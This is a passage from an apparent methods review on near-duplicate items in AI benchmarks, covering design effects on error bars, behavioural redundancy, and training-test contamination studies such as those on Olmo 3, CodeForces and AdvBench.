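The comparison is somewhat unfair to BFCL. A server in the sample has 14.2 tools on average and a BFCL task has 1.8, so excluding matches from the same source removes about 13 candidates for a real tool and fewer than one for a BFCL tool. Afsar acknowledges that this partly explains why BFCL's rate hardly changed, but it doesn't explain why the rate for real tools fell to zero. One team may also have written many of the benchmark's tasks, so two tasks may be less independent than two servers by different developers. Because Afsar fitted the TF-IDF weights separately to each collection, a score of 0.70 does not mean quite the same thing in all three.

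UltraTool's low rate suggests that high repetition isn't a general problem with artificial benchmarks. But TF-IDF misses tools that do the same thing under different descriptions, so all the rates may be too low.

### Uneven weights in a test score

Most test scores are averages in which each item counts equally, so a question with eleven near-copies counts twelve times. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, checked for near-copies in their framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities. One part sends a model 200 queries about hazardous chemistry and biology, then records how often the model does not comply and how severe its answers are when it does.

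At a threshold of 0.80 for Jaccard similarity on eight-character shingles, all the repeats among the 200 queries came from ProtocolQA, an existing set of questions on laboratory procedures. The 66 ProtocolQA queries formed 28 groups: one each of 12, 9, 7 and 4 queries, four of 3, two of 2, and 18 single queries. None of the other 134 queries had a match, so the dataset contains 162 distinct queries.

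ProtocolQA accounts for 33% of the score when each query counts once, and 17% when each group of near-copies counts once. When Jin and colleagues recomputed their results by group, the share of queries on which Claude Opus 4.5 did not comply rose from 23.0% to 28.4%. Both figures correspond to the same 46 queries, out of 200 and then out of 162, which is only possible if none of the 46 had a near-copy. The model answered every repeated laboratory question, so counting the repeats separately had lowered the rate.

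Nearly all the repeated queries were questions that the models were willing to answer, so the duplication shifted the averages. Jin and colleagues write that it does not do so "in expectation", which would be true if the repeats were a random selection. The effect was small, since the twelve models kept the same order and the average severity of their answers changed by less than one point.

Repeats are a problem because they set the weights without anyone having chosen them. Counting each group of repeats once isn't automatically the correct weighting either, since a benchmark builder might want laboratory procedures to count for a third of the score.

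### Error bars that are too narrow

Repeats also make a score look more precise than it is. Suppose that a test has N items, that each result has variance σ², and that results from different groups are independent. Two results from the same group have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if one says nothing about the other and 1 if they always agree. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². A group of n items contains n(n − 1) ordered pairs, so

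variance of the average = σ² × (N + ρ Σ n(n − 1)) / N²

where the sum runs over the groups. For N independent items the variance would be σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = N² / (N + ρ Σ n(n − 1))

If every group has m items, this simplifies to N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ). The denominator is called the design effect, and survey statisticians have long used it for samples that include several people from one household or village.

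Jin and colleagues say that an interval that treats their 200 queries as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162) = 1.11. The following calculation is not in their paper but uses their published group sizes. The sum of n(n − 1) over the groups is 132 + 72 + 42 + 12 + 24 + 4 = 286, so the effective sample size is 40,000 / (200 + 286ρ). The last column gives the effective sample size for a different score, an average that weights each group equally.

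| ρ | Effective size, one vote per query | Correct width relative to the usual interval | Effective size, one vote per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.00 | 169 |
| 0.25 | 147 | 1.17 | 167 |
| 0.5 | 117 | 1.31 | 166 |
| 0.75 | 97 | 1.44 | 164 |
| 1 | 82 | 1.56 | 162 |

The number of distinct queries, 162, is the right effective size when near-copies always agree and each group has one vote. The ordinary average does much worse in that case, because a lucky or unlucky result on the largest group counts twelve times. The factor of 1.11 is right for the ordinary average only if ρ is about 0.16. The effective size with one vote per group hardly depends on ρ, and it is the larger of the two once ρ exceeds about 0.13. That makes grouping attractive when nobody has measured ρ. (The calculation assumes that all queries have the same variance, which is doubtful for compliance when models answer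 nearly all of the repeated ones.)

At ρ = 1 the formula becomes N²/Σn², which is the same quantity as Zheng and Xu's effective number of groups.

### How strongly repeated items agree

ρ is exactly 1 when the text is identical and the model always gives the same answer to the same text. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) describes such a case in M4, a dataset for training and testing programs that distinguish human from machine writing. Its research abstracts section has about 15,000 human documents, but these are 2,999 abstracts with about five identical copies each, because the dataset stores each abstract once for every text generator. An error bar calculated as if all 15,000 were independent is too narrow by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. The study found no measurable inflation of the scores and describes the copies as a defect in effective dataset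 size.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured ρ for template siblings in GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that turns each of a set of school maths problems into many variants with different names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, changing only the number of templates they came from.

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | How often a nominal 95% interval contained the true score |
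|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% |

The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, so nothing in the reported result would have warned a reader.

Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from some of the templates and used it to predict the spread of scores on others. For ten templates with ten variants each, the design effect predicts a standard deviation √(1 + 9 × 0.74) = 2.8 times that of the 100-template draw. The measured ratio was 3.52. The formula underestimated it because the 100-template draw included much of the limited supply of templates, which made its score vary less than the formula predicts. Correcting for the size of the supply raised the predicted ratio to 3.49.

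This ρ applies to results averaged over 16 attempts per problem. With a single attempt it would be lower, because chance affects each attempt independently. Older figures for MGSM, which has the same 250 problems in ten languages, are consistent with this, since Miller's two standard errors imply a ρ of about 0.28.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about faults in industrial equipment. Its questions come from 118 expert rules, with about 45 per rule. The paper reports a much higher ρ, about 0.9, and an effective sample size of about 130, which widens a 95% interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

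Other figures in the same paper imply a smaller correction. A model's accuracy varies across rules with an average standard deviation of 22.2 points. Dividing by √118 gives a standard error of about 2.0 points for the overall score, or an interval of ±4.0, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.24 between single answers. The value of 0.9 seems to measure the consistency of the 45-question averages, but the formula requires the correlation between individual questions. The correct interval is still more than three times as wide as the naive one, and the two best models, at 77.4% and 76.6%, are too close to separate. A test that treats rules as the observations gives a p-value of 0.51 for the difference between them.

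Items from the same source can also be nearly independent. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Across 129 publicly submitted systems, Qiu found a median ρ of only 0.03 between tasks from the same project. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points.

A small ρ still matters when the groups are large, because the design effect multiplies ρ by the group size. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. Here ρ is the correlation, within a subject, of the per-question differences between the two models. For the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the top ten, the median ρ was 0.001, but the median design effect was 1.9. One pair had a design effect of 31.5 because one model's lead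 was concentrated in certain subjects. The number of questions needed to separate those two models rose from 432 to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

The formula works for any grouping that explains some of the variation, even when the grouped examples are not repeats. Qiu grouped 500 competition maths problems by subject and difficulty. The problems had no known common source, but the groups had a ρ of 0.40 and the formula predicted the extra spread fairly well. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulties fixed from draw to draw, the ordinary intervals were wide enough again. A high ρ therefore doesn't prove that a benchmark contains repeated examples.

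### Questions that rank models the same way

Two questions can share hardly any words and still be redundant if every model that solves one also solves the other. This redundancy is behavioural, whereas similarity scores measure textual redundancy. Detecting it requires results from many models on the same questions.

Wang, Wang and colleagues measure both in EssenceBench. For each pair of questions, they compute how strongly right and wrong answers correlate across many models on a public leaderboard. Their example of behavioural redundancy in GSM8K, a school maths dataset, pairs a question about a history test with one about silver and gold pesos, both of which take several steps of weighted sums.

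Their example of textual redundancy is a pair of questions about the sizes of three lockers. One gives the size of the smallest locker and asks for the largest (40 cubic inches), and the other gives the largest and asks for the smallest (3 cubic inches). The pair is similar to questions written from the same template, which dataset builders disagree about.

EssenceBench discards questions that pass either threshold, then searches for the subset that best predicts each model's score on the full benchmark. With 200 GSM8K questions, the typical prediction error was 0.86 points, against 1.95 for 200 random questions. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of about 10,000 questions on everyday situations, 400 questions placed every model within 5% of its true rank, measured as a share of the number of models. With 50 questions, 94.6% of the models were within 10% of their true rank, but only 73.8% were within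 5%. The paper's abstract gives 95% for the 5% limit, which its detailed results do not support.

The correlation across models can wrongly suggest repetition. Strong models get most questions right and weak ones get many wrong, so results on two unrelated questions will correlate whenever the models differ widely in ability. Results from models closer in ability might show that the same two questions test quite different things.

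*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the team behind the Qwen language models, measures the behavioural redundancy of a whole benchmark instead of a pair. The idea is to see how few questions preserve the ranking of a group of models. For each possible number of questions n, the team averages Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings, over random subsets of that size. A τ of 1 means that the subset ranks the models exactly as the full benchmark does. The redundancy of a benchmark with N questions is then the average over all subset sizes:

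R = (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N) / N

Computing R requires running every model on the whole benchmark, so the team also developed a substitute that needs only one model. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to record which features each question activates. If additional questions soon stop activating new features, the benchmark counts as redundant. Across 17 benchmarks, the substitute had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with R, which was computed from 26 partly trained versions of models.

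Redundancy did not depend only on benchmark size. GSM8K, with 1,319 questions, was more redundant than a 3,000-question general-knowledge benchmark, and SuperGPQA, with 26,529 questions, had relatively low redundancy.

R does not count repeats, however, because it depends on how far apart the models are as well as on the questions. Suppose no two questions in a benchmark are alike. If one model answers 90% correctly and another answers 50%, twenty random questions will almost always put the two in the right order. If the models score 80% and 78%, the same twenty questions will do so only slightly more often than chance. The 26 versions differed in training time and data mix, and a question that adds nothing to their ranking may still separate two models that are close together.

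The Qwen team does not treat high redundancy as a defect, because extra questions reduce the variance of the score. For ranking models during development, they see it as a chance to cut evaluation costs at a modest loss of reliability, and they leave that choice to the evaluator. Textual repeats are harder to defend this way, because a second copy of an identical question adds only another attempt at the first, while two different problems that take the same method can still reveal different mistakes.

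## Overlap between training and test data

If a copy of a test question is in the training data, the model may have learned the answer during training, whereas a duplicate within the test set only gives the question extra weight. To look for copies in the training data, researchers compare each test item with all of that data and record the similarity score of its closest match.

### The best match for each test item

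For a test item x, the best-match score is its highest similarity to any training item t:

best(x) = max sim(x, t), over all t in the training set

Researchers usually summarise these scores as an overlap rate, the share of test items with best(x) ≥ τ, or as a mean over the test set. Suppose five test items have best scores of 0.97, 0.91, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.42. The overlap rate at 0.9 is 40% and the mean is 0.70. Another test set whose items all score 0.70 has the same mean but no overlap at 0.9. The mean is therefore a poor measure of how many test items are copies, though it roughly indicates how similar a test set is to its training data.

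Both summaries tend to rise with the size of the training set, because every additional text is another chance of a high score. If each unrelated text independently reaches the threshold with probability p, at least one of M texts reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^M. For p = 0.000001, this is 1% with 10,000 training texts and 63% with a million. A threshold that rarely produces false matches on a small dataset can therefore flag most of a test set when reused on a web corpus.

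Developers can also raise best-match scores without including any test items. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) describe a pipeline for choosing web pages to train on. They embedded about a million web documents along with the training splits of the nine benchmarks they evaluate on, and scored each document by its highest cosine similarity to any benchmark example. They trained a small classifier to recognise documents like those in the top 10%. A page enters the corpus if either this classifier or a more general quality classifier accepts it. This is the same maximum similarity, computed for each training document instead of each test item, but here a high score is a reason to keep a text.

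### Counting from the test side or the training side

An overlap rate has a direction. Lee and colleagues counted near-duplicates both ways in four datasets that developers used for language models in 2021.

| Dataset | Training examples with a near-duplicate in validation | Validation examples with a near-duplicate in training |
|---|---|---|
| C4 (web pages) | 1.59% | 4.60% |
| RealNews (news articles) | 1.25% | 14.35% |
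| LM1B (sentences from news) | 0.07% | 4.92% |
| Wiki-40B (Wikipedia) | 0.26% | 0.72% |

The right-hand column matters when interpreting a score, because it gives the share of test examples that may have appeared in the model's training data. The left-hand column gives the share of training data that a clean-up would delete. Removing the overlap in LM1B would mean deleting either 0.07% of the training examples or 4.92% of the validation examples.

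That difference is one reason people usually delete the training copy and keep the test item. A benchmark also has to stay the same for everyone, since scores on different subsets are not comparable. The copied items may not be typical of the test, either. Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces competition problems were more likely to have a semantic duplicate in the training data, so dropping the duplicated problems would leave a harder test.

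The share of training documents that match a benchmark can be small even when many test questions are affected. In *K2-Horizon*, the highest share was 0.026%, in the reasoning data for fine-tuning, and it was 0.01% or less in 35 of the 37 datasets with any match. But 0.01% of ten million documents is 1,000 documents, and GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, has only 1,319 test questions. Without the share of test questions that have a match, readers can't tell whether those documents match a few questions or most of them.

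Developers also differ in which benchmark items they check for overlap. For GSM8K and ARC (a set of science questions), *K2-Horizon* counted only matches with the test split. *Olmo 3* searched for every split of every benchmark in its evaluation suite, because it had added questions from the training splits to some of its tests.

The threshold for a match between training and test items can differ from the one for matches within the training data. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to check claims by asking questions about them, uses a cosine threshold of 0.70 within the training data. Between a training claim and a held-out one, it requires a cosine of 0.90 or a Jaccard similarity of 0.7. A training claim that scores 0.85 against another training claim is therefore removed, while one that scores 0.85 against a test claim may stay. Reflection made the opposite choice, and its reasoning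 seems better, since a missed test copy does more harm than a missed training copy. *DecomposeRL* states that the higher value helps preserve the held-out distribution, but it deletes only training claims, so the held-out claims would stay the same at any threshold.

### Which part of an item to match

Many test items have several parts, and one part can also appear in the training data without the others. In conditional similarity tasks, each item has two sentences and a condition, and the model rates how similar the sentences are with respect to that condition. *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement* (2025) counts exact overlaps between the original training and test sets of one such dataset in five ways.

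| Part that recurs in training | Share of the test side |
|---|---|
| The condition | 40.75% |
| One sentence | 27.08% |
| One sentence with its condition | 1.96% |
| Both sentences | 0.38% |
| Both sentences with the condition | 0.042% |

The last row amounts to two items. The paper warns that the overlap in sentences and conditions may inflate scores. That is possible, but a training sentence that reappears with a new partner and a new condition needs a new rating, so the model can't just recall the answer. The 0.042% covers only exact copies of whole items, and a paraphrase of both sentences would not show up in any row. It is hard to interpret an overlap figure without knowing which part of the items the researchers compared.

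### Measurements from 2020 to 2023

Early studies mostly examined datasets whose creators had divided one collection into training and test splits. When the division is random, the overlap between splits is about the same as the repetition within the training split. Lee and colleagues found this pattern in two of the datasets they examined, RealNews (14.35% overlap, 13.63% repetition) and LM1B (4.92% overlap, 4.86% repetition).

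Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, found a similar problem in three sets of factual questions. They searched for paraphrases by answer because they did not trust any automatic score to find them. For each of 1,000 test questions per dataset, annotators saw up to 50 training questions with the same or a similar answer, and marked any that asked the same thing. If there were more than 50, they saw those that shared the most words with the test question. Annotators found a paraphrase in training for 32.5% of the test questions in Natural Questions, 33.6% in TriviaQA and 27.5% in WebQuestions. Two people each labelled the same 100 questions and agreed 93% of the time.

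A check for identical text would have found no duplicate questions in any of the three datasets. In a sample of 100 overlapping pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. Even these pairs can fall below a commonly used similarity threshold because the questions are short. "Who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie" share seven of nine distinct words, a Jaccard similarity of 0.78. "Who has scored more goals in the premier league" and "most goals scored by a premier league player" have a similarity of 0.31.

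Searching by answer avoids this problem and uses no similarity threshold. It also filters out questions with similar wording but different answers before they reach the annotators. But it misses duplicates whose answers are written differently, so Lewis and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound.

They also built a simple system that copies the answer of the most similar training question. It scored 26.7% on Natural Questions, slightly above the 26.5% of BART, a language model they had trained to answer from memory. On questions whose answers did not occur in the training data, BART scored 0.8%. BART is small by today's standards, and current models learn facts from far more than one dataset, so the gap would be different now.

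Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023) extended the copying test to eleven datasets in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*. They embedded each test example, found its nearest training example by cosine similarity, and copied that example's label. They also proposed a summary score, InsSim, based on how close each test example is to its nearest training examples. The table gives the accuracy of copying on five of the datasets, with a general encoder and with one they trained on the task first.

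| Dataset | Random labels | Copying, general encoder | Copying, encoder trained on the task | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (who a sentence refers to) | 49.6% | 51.8% | 49.8% | 78.4% |
| ANLI (inference, written to fool models) | 33.9% | 35.3% | 56.3% | 57.4% |
| MNLI (inference) | 33.2% | 45.9% | 89.1% | 89.9% |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 48.9% | 78.9% | 95.1% | 96.8% |
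| AG News (topic of news articles) | 25.7% | 89.8% | 93.8% | 95.5% |

Kambhatla and colleagues treat good results from copying the nearest training example's output as a sign of overlap, and conclude that datasets of naturally occurring text overlap more than artificial or adversarial ones. The conclusion is plausible, but successfully copying a label is weaker evidence of overlap than successfully copying an answer. AG News has only four topics, so the nearest article can have the right label without repeating any text. For example, two stories about different companies' profits would both be labeled as business.

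The figures for the task-trained encoder are even weaker evidence of overlap. Training on the task pulls examples with the same label together, so copying on MNLI improves from 45.9% to 89.1% even though the texts are the same. The task-trained encoder also picks different neighbours. For a question about who heads the executive department of West Virginia's government, the general encoder picked a question about the head of the executive branch, while the task-trained encoder picked one about who began a Protestant movement in Zurich. Across Natural Questions, the average word overlap between a test example and its nearest neighbour was 0.630 with the general encoder and 0.367 with the task-trained one.

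Training set size also mattered in their results. With 500 training examples, copying with the general encoder scored 79.7% on AG News, about ten points lower than with the full training set.

### Benchmarks and training sets with a common source

Language models now train on text from thousands of sources, so comparing a dataset's test split with its own training split is no longer enough to find overlap. New benchmarks often reuse questions from old ones, and training sets include material from benchmarks.

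*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, which merges 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items. The researchers applied the best-match measure to every ordered pair of benchmarks, computing the share of benchmark A's items on a given subject whose nearest neighbour among B's items on that subject has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9. Comparing only items on the same subject keeps a shared topic from counting as overlap between benchmarks. But it can miss a match if the program that assigns subjects labels the two versions differently. This program agreed with existing subject labels 87.1% of the time.

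At 0.9 or above, they found 285 pairs among the English benchmarks, almost all of them word-for-word copies. The count hardly changed between 0.98 and 1.00. About 280 of the 285 came from just three pairs of benchmarks:

- About 100 questions on US civics and general knowledge are in both MMLU, a large multi-subject test, and SeaEval.
- About 100 maths word problems are in both GSM8K and ToolQA, a test of tool use.
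- About 80 maths problems are in both MATH and MMLU.

The overlap percentage here also depends on which benchmark it is measured against. BenchHub has 14,042 questions from MMLU and 275 from SeaEval. If each of the 100 pairs involves a different question, the overlap is 0.7% of MMLU but about 36% of SeaEval. Someone who averages the two scores counts those questions twice. A developer who trains on one benchmark also exposes the model to part of the other, perhaps without knowing it.

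A small total like 285 doesn't rule out paraphrases, since the English encoder gives relatively few sentence pairs high similarity scores. In Tacheny's comparison of six encoders, all-mpnet gave the fewest pairs a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more.

The overlap can be much larger when a training set draws on a benchmark's source. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, studied whether safety-related text near the end of pretraining affects how a model later refuses harmful requests. Before testing refusal, they compared the test prompts with the sources of that text.

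| Test of refusal | Prompts | Found in the training sources | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 1,000 | 196 | 19.6% |
| XSTest (harmful prompts) | 200 | 3 | 1.5% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 2 | 0.4% |

Of the 196 BeaverTails prompts, 185 matched exactly because BeaverTails was one of the sources for the safety text. Pooling all 1,720 prompts would give an overlap of about 12% and hide that nearly all of it came from BeaverTails.

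Lu and colleagues deleted the 196 prompts from the test, rather than following the usual practice of deleting the matching text from the training data. That suits their experiment because they compare their own models with one another on the same prompts and don't need scores comparable to anyone else's. Dropping test items is also the only option for anyone testing a finished model whose training data they can't change. However, the remaining 804 prompts are a different test from the original BeaverTails set, so a refusal rate on them should not go into a table with published results on all 1,000.

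### How deep to search in Olmo 3's data

Few developers publish all their training data, so outsiders can rarely measure how much a language model's training data overlaps with its tests. Olmo 3 is an exception. Its developers removed benchmark text with a tool that samples runs of words at regular intervals in each document. When a run also occurs in a benchmark, the tool extends the match in both directions, checks the neighbouring runs, and deletes the document if enough of them also match. The developers focused on midtraining, a late stage of base model training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training.

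Spiesberger and colleagues found the copies of ZebraLogic puzzles in data for a still later stage, reinforcement learning. They looked at the ten closest matches for each of the benchmark's 1,000 puzzles. At least 49.5% of all the puzzles had an exact copy, as did 70% or more of those with a grid of 4 × 4 or larger. Olmo 3's developers have since fixed the error. A clean-up protects a benchmark only if it covers every stage of training.

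Semantic duplicates were far more common than exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded all the data for the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, 260 GB of text in total. For each test item, they retrieved the closest texts from each of five training datasets and had a language model judge the pairs. The share of items with a semantic duplicate depended on how many matches they checked.

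| Benchmark | Closest match only | Closest 100 matches |
|---|---|---|
| CodeForces (468 problems) | 28.4% | 75.9% |
| MBPP (short Python exercises) | about 90% | 100% |

(An appendix to the paper gives 77.5% instead of 75.9%.) The training data is the same in both columns. Cosine similarity does not rank semantic duplicates perfectly, so the closest text to a CodeForces problem is often a different problem on a similar theme, while a real duplicate ranks twentieth or sixtieth. Checking only the closest match would have found less than half of this contamination. Checking more than 100 matches would very likely find more, as the researchers point out, and so would searching the 99% of the pretraining data that they left out.

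Checking more matches per item also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake, and a single false label is enough to count an item as contaminated. If the judge wrongly accepts a share f of unrelated pairs, and its errors are independent, then checking k unrelated pairs produces at least one false duplicate with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. On hand-labelled MBPP pairs, the judge accepted 4.5% of the unrelated ones. At that rate, 100 unrelated matches would produce at least one false duplicate 99% of the time, so with that many matches, even a benchmark with no duplicates could appear 100% contaminated. The figure of about 90% from checking only the closest match is much better evidence that MBPP is heavily contaminated.

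On CodeForces the judge accepted none of the 23 unrelated pairs, but an error rate of 0.5% could easily go unnoticed in such a small sample. Over 100 matches, that rate would produce a false duplicate for 39% of the problems that have no real one. Spiesberger and colleagues had a stronger model recheck the accepted pairs, which should remove many such errors. Still, the rise from 28.4% to 75.9% probably includes some false duplicates as well as real ones that the shallow search missed.

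The definition of a duplicate matters as much as the depth. The researchers sorted all 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs and a sample of 1,200 MBPP pairs by type.

| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same wording | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming or human language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
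| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the matches in the first three rows, 27% for CodeForces and 30% for MBPP, are the test problem in another form. One of the looser matches pairs an MBPP task with the well-known exercise of finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string, which becomes the exercise if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1. A model that has learned the exercise still has to make this connection, which many people would call a legitimate test of skill. Under a stricter definition of a duplicate, the 75.9% for CodeForces would be lower, but the table isn't enough to calculate by how much because some problems have several duplicates of different kinds.

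### How much standard decontamination removes

Spiesberger and colleagues then reproduced the decontamination methods that several developers described and ran them on the confirmed pairs. The table gives the share of pairs each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared string of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
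| Olmo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8, with shared runs of 13 words | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Two methods designed for program code, separately | not run | 0.20–0.21% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No method removed more than about 6.5% of the pairs. This figure understates how well the methods did on CodeForces, because they were not designed to find different problems that use the same algorithm. If every CodeForces pair they caught matched a test problem with another form of the same problem, all the methods together would have removed about 40% of such pairs.

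The same calculation gives less than 2% for MBPP, so the broad definition explains little of the failure there. MBPP tasks are often a single short sentence, such as a request for a function that finds the volume of a sphere. A paraphrase of such a sentence rarely shares 13 consecutive words with it, and a Java version of the solution shares almost no text with the Python one.

The test also probably understates the share of duplicates that these methods would remove from uncleaned data. Olmo 3's developers had already removed benchmark matches from part of the data, so many of the easiest copies were gone.

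Results on maths data were similar, even under a much narrower definition of contamination that excluded problems built from the same template. In Xin's comparison, exact matching and word overlap together found only 30% of the confirmed cases.

Most developers' published methods rely on matching text. Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5, and every method that a developer named looked for shared runs of words, ranging from 10 to 20 tokens. Only the report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a check for meaning, and it gave no details. Some newer projects go beyond text matching. IronLLM's developers, for example, combined embeddings with a language-model judge. But *K2-Horizon*, published in November 2026, still relies on shared runs of tokens, so the training data could contain many paraphrased test questions despite the low match rates.

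## How much the results change with the threshold

The measured rate of repetition depends on the threshold, so a careful study measures it at several values, which is called a threshold sweep. *CREDENCE*, a study of methods for breaking a sentence into separate claims, counts two claims from the same sentence as repeats if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. It reports the share of claims that repeat another, and recomputes this rate at thresholds of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 for 8,400 outputs from four language models. Lowering the threshold from 0.92 to 0.80 raised the rate by 10 to 11 percentage points, and raising it to 0.95 cut the rate by 2 to 3 points.

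These changes are large relative to the rates. At a threshold of 0.92, the four models' rates on news sentences were 2.1%, 2.1%, 2.6% and 4.3%. Adding 10 or 11 points makes them three to six times as high. Subtracting 2 or 3 points removes about half or more of the highest rate and nearly all of the lowest.

### Testing the case for 0.92

The rate is low at thresholds between 0.90 and 0.95, but it seems to fall about as steeply there as at lower thresholds. In the developers' own figures, it falls by 0.8 to 0.9 points for each 0.01 of threshold between 0.80 and 0.92, and by 0.7 to 1.0 points between 0.92 and 0.95. The developers nevertheless call 0.92 the optimal operating point, partly because they consider the curve flat between 0.90 and 0.95.

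Even a completely flat stretch of the curve can mean that the threshold is too strict to flag anything. *A Geometric Profile of Semantic Information in Text* (2026) merges similar sentences in book chapters at a range of thresholds. On average, 79.8% of the sentences remained at a threshold of 0.50, 93.3% at 0.60, 98.5% at 0.70, and all of them at 0.80 and 0.90. The paper treats the flat stretch from 0.80 to 0.90 as a reason to avoid that range. It recommends 0.70 for ordinary prose and 0.90 only for tests with deliberately constructed near-copies.

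The chosen threshold is close to the bend in the curve, which fell between 0.55 and 0.75 on 16 test passages. The bend marks where the number of flagged sentences starts to climb as the threshold drops, but it doesn't show whether the newly flagged sentences are repeats. In a book chapter, many of the 1.5% of sentences removed at 0.70 may be distinct sentences on the same subject.

The rest of the argument for 0.92 relies on examples of distinct claims that 0.80 would merge and paraphrases that 0.95 would mostly miss. These are reasons to avoid both ends of the range, but not to prefer 0.92 to 0.88 or 0.90. The developers also describe a false match that no threshold in this range handles well. "John Smith chaired the committee" and "John Smith approved the resolution" can score about 0.94, and the genuine paraphrases score between 0.93 and 0.95.

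They also labelled 200 flagged pairs by hand, classing 71.6% as true duplicates, 26.2% as near-paraphrases, 2.0% as borderline and 0.1% as false matches. (One pair in 200 is 0.5%, so these can't be simple counts.) The low share of false matches suggests high precision at 0.92, although annotators disagreed about whether the near-paraphrases were redundant. A lower threshold may be no worse, because if almost everything above 0.92 is a repeat, many pairs just below it may be repeats too. Checking this would require labels on pairs between about 0.85 and 0.92. The same threshold can also give much lower precision with a different score and corpus. Nguyen and colleagues used 0.92, and only 28% of the pages they flagged were real duplicates.

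Spiesberger and colleagues measured the share of true duplicates at each similarity score, which a plain threshold sweep leaves out. They used a language model to label 128,408 pairs of training texts and CodeForces problems. The share of duplicates was below 1% at cosines under about 0.35 and rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7. They suggest a practical threshold of 0.5 to 0.6, in the steepest part of the curve. That range is sensible for collecting candidates for a judge, but it would be fragile as a final rule, because a pair that only just passes is probably still not a duplicate, and a small shift in the threshold changes how many such pairs get through.

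### AdvBench and a sample of GSM8K

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared datasets at similarity thresholds from 0.70 to 0.99. They called an item unique if its similarity to every other item in its set was below the threshold. They examined AdvBench, which has 520 requests, and HarmBench, both sets of harmful requests for testing whether models refuse. Since no threshold for high similarity is universally accepted, they ran the same check on random samples of GSM8K, the school maths dataset, each the same size as the safety dataset it was compared with.

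| Set | Threshold | Items with at least one partner |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.85 | about 89% |
| AdvBench | 0.95 | over 45% |
| AdvBench | 0.99 | over 11% |
| GSM8K sample of AdvBench's size | 0.85 | about 6% |
| HarmBench | 0.85 | 16% |
| GSM8K sample of HarmBench's size | 0.85 | 3.5% |

At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench is unique, compared with nearly 94% of the GSM8K sample. AdvBench's unique share ranges from 89% to 11% depending on the threshold, so no single figure describes how repetitive it is. The comparison with GSM8K depends much less on the threshold, since both safety sets had considerably more repetition than their GSM8K samples at most thresholds.

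Golchin and Wetter also found the threshold at which 85% of a set's items count as unique. It is 0.99 for AdvBench and 0.85 for its GSM8K sample, and 0.90 for HarmBench and 0.80 for its sample. A target share is easier to explain than a threshold, but choosing one is no less arbitrary.

About 57 items in AdvBench are unique at a threshold of 0.85, but the number of distinct requests is higher because each group of repeats adds one. Depending on the sizes of the groups, the total could be from 58 to about 288. The researchers argue that the prompts in each group test essentially the same harmful intent, so repeats can make a model look safer than it is.

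Even when the sizes are matched, the two datasets contain different kinds of text. AdvBench items are short commands about harmful acts, while GSM8K items are longer stories with names and numbers. An encoder may give two short commands on the same theme a higher similarity score than two of these stories, even if neither pair repeats anything. This could explain some of the gap at 0.85, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 11% of AdvBench items that still have a partner at 0.99.

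### Why the sets must be the same size

Chance matches raise the redundancy rate as a dataset grows, just as they raise overlap rates when the training data grow. If each pair passes the threshold by chance with probability 0.0001, about 5% of items match at least one other item in a set of 500, and about 63% do in a set of 10,000. The larger set looks far more repetitive, although two texts drawn from it are no more likely to match.

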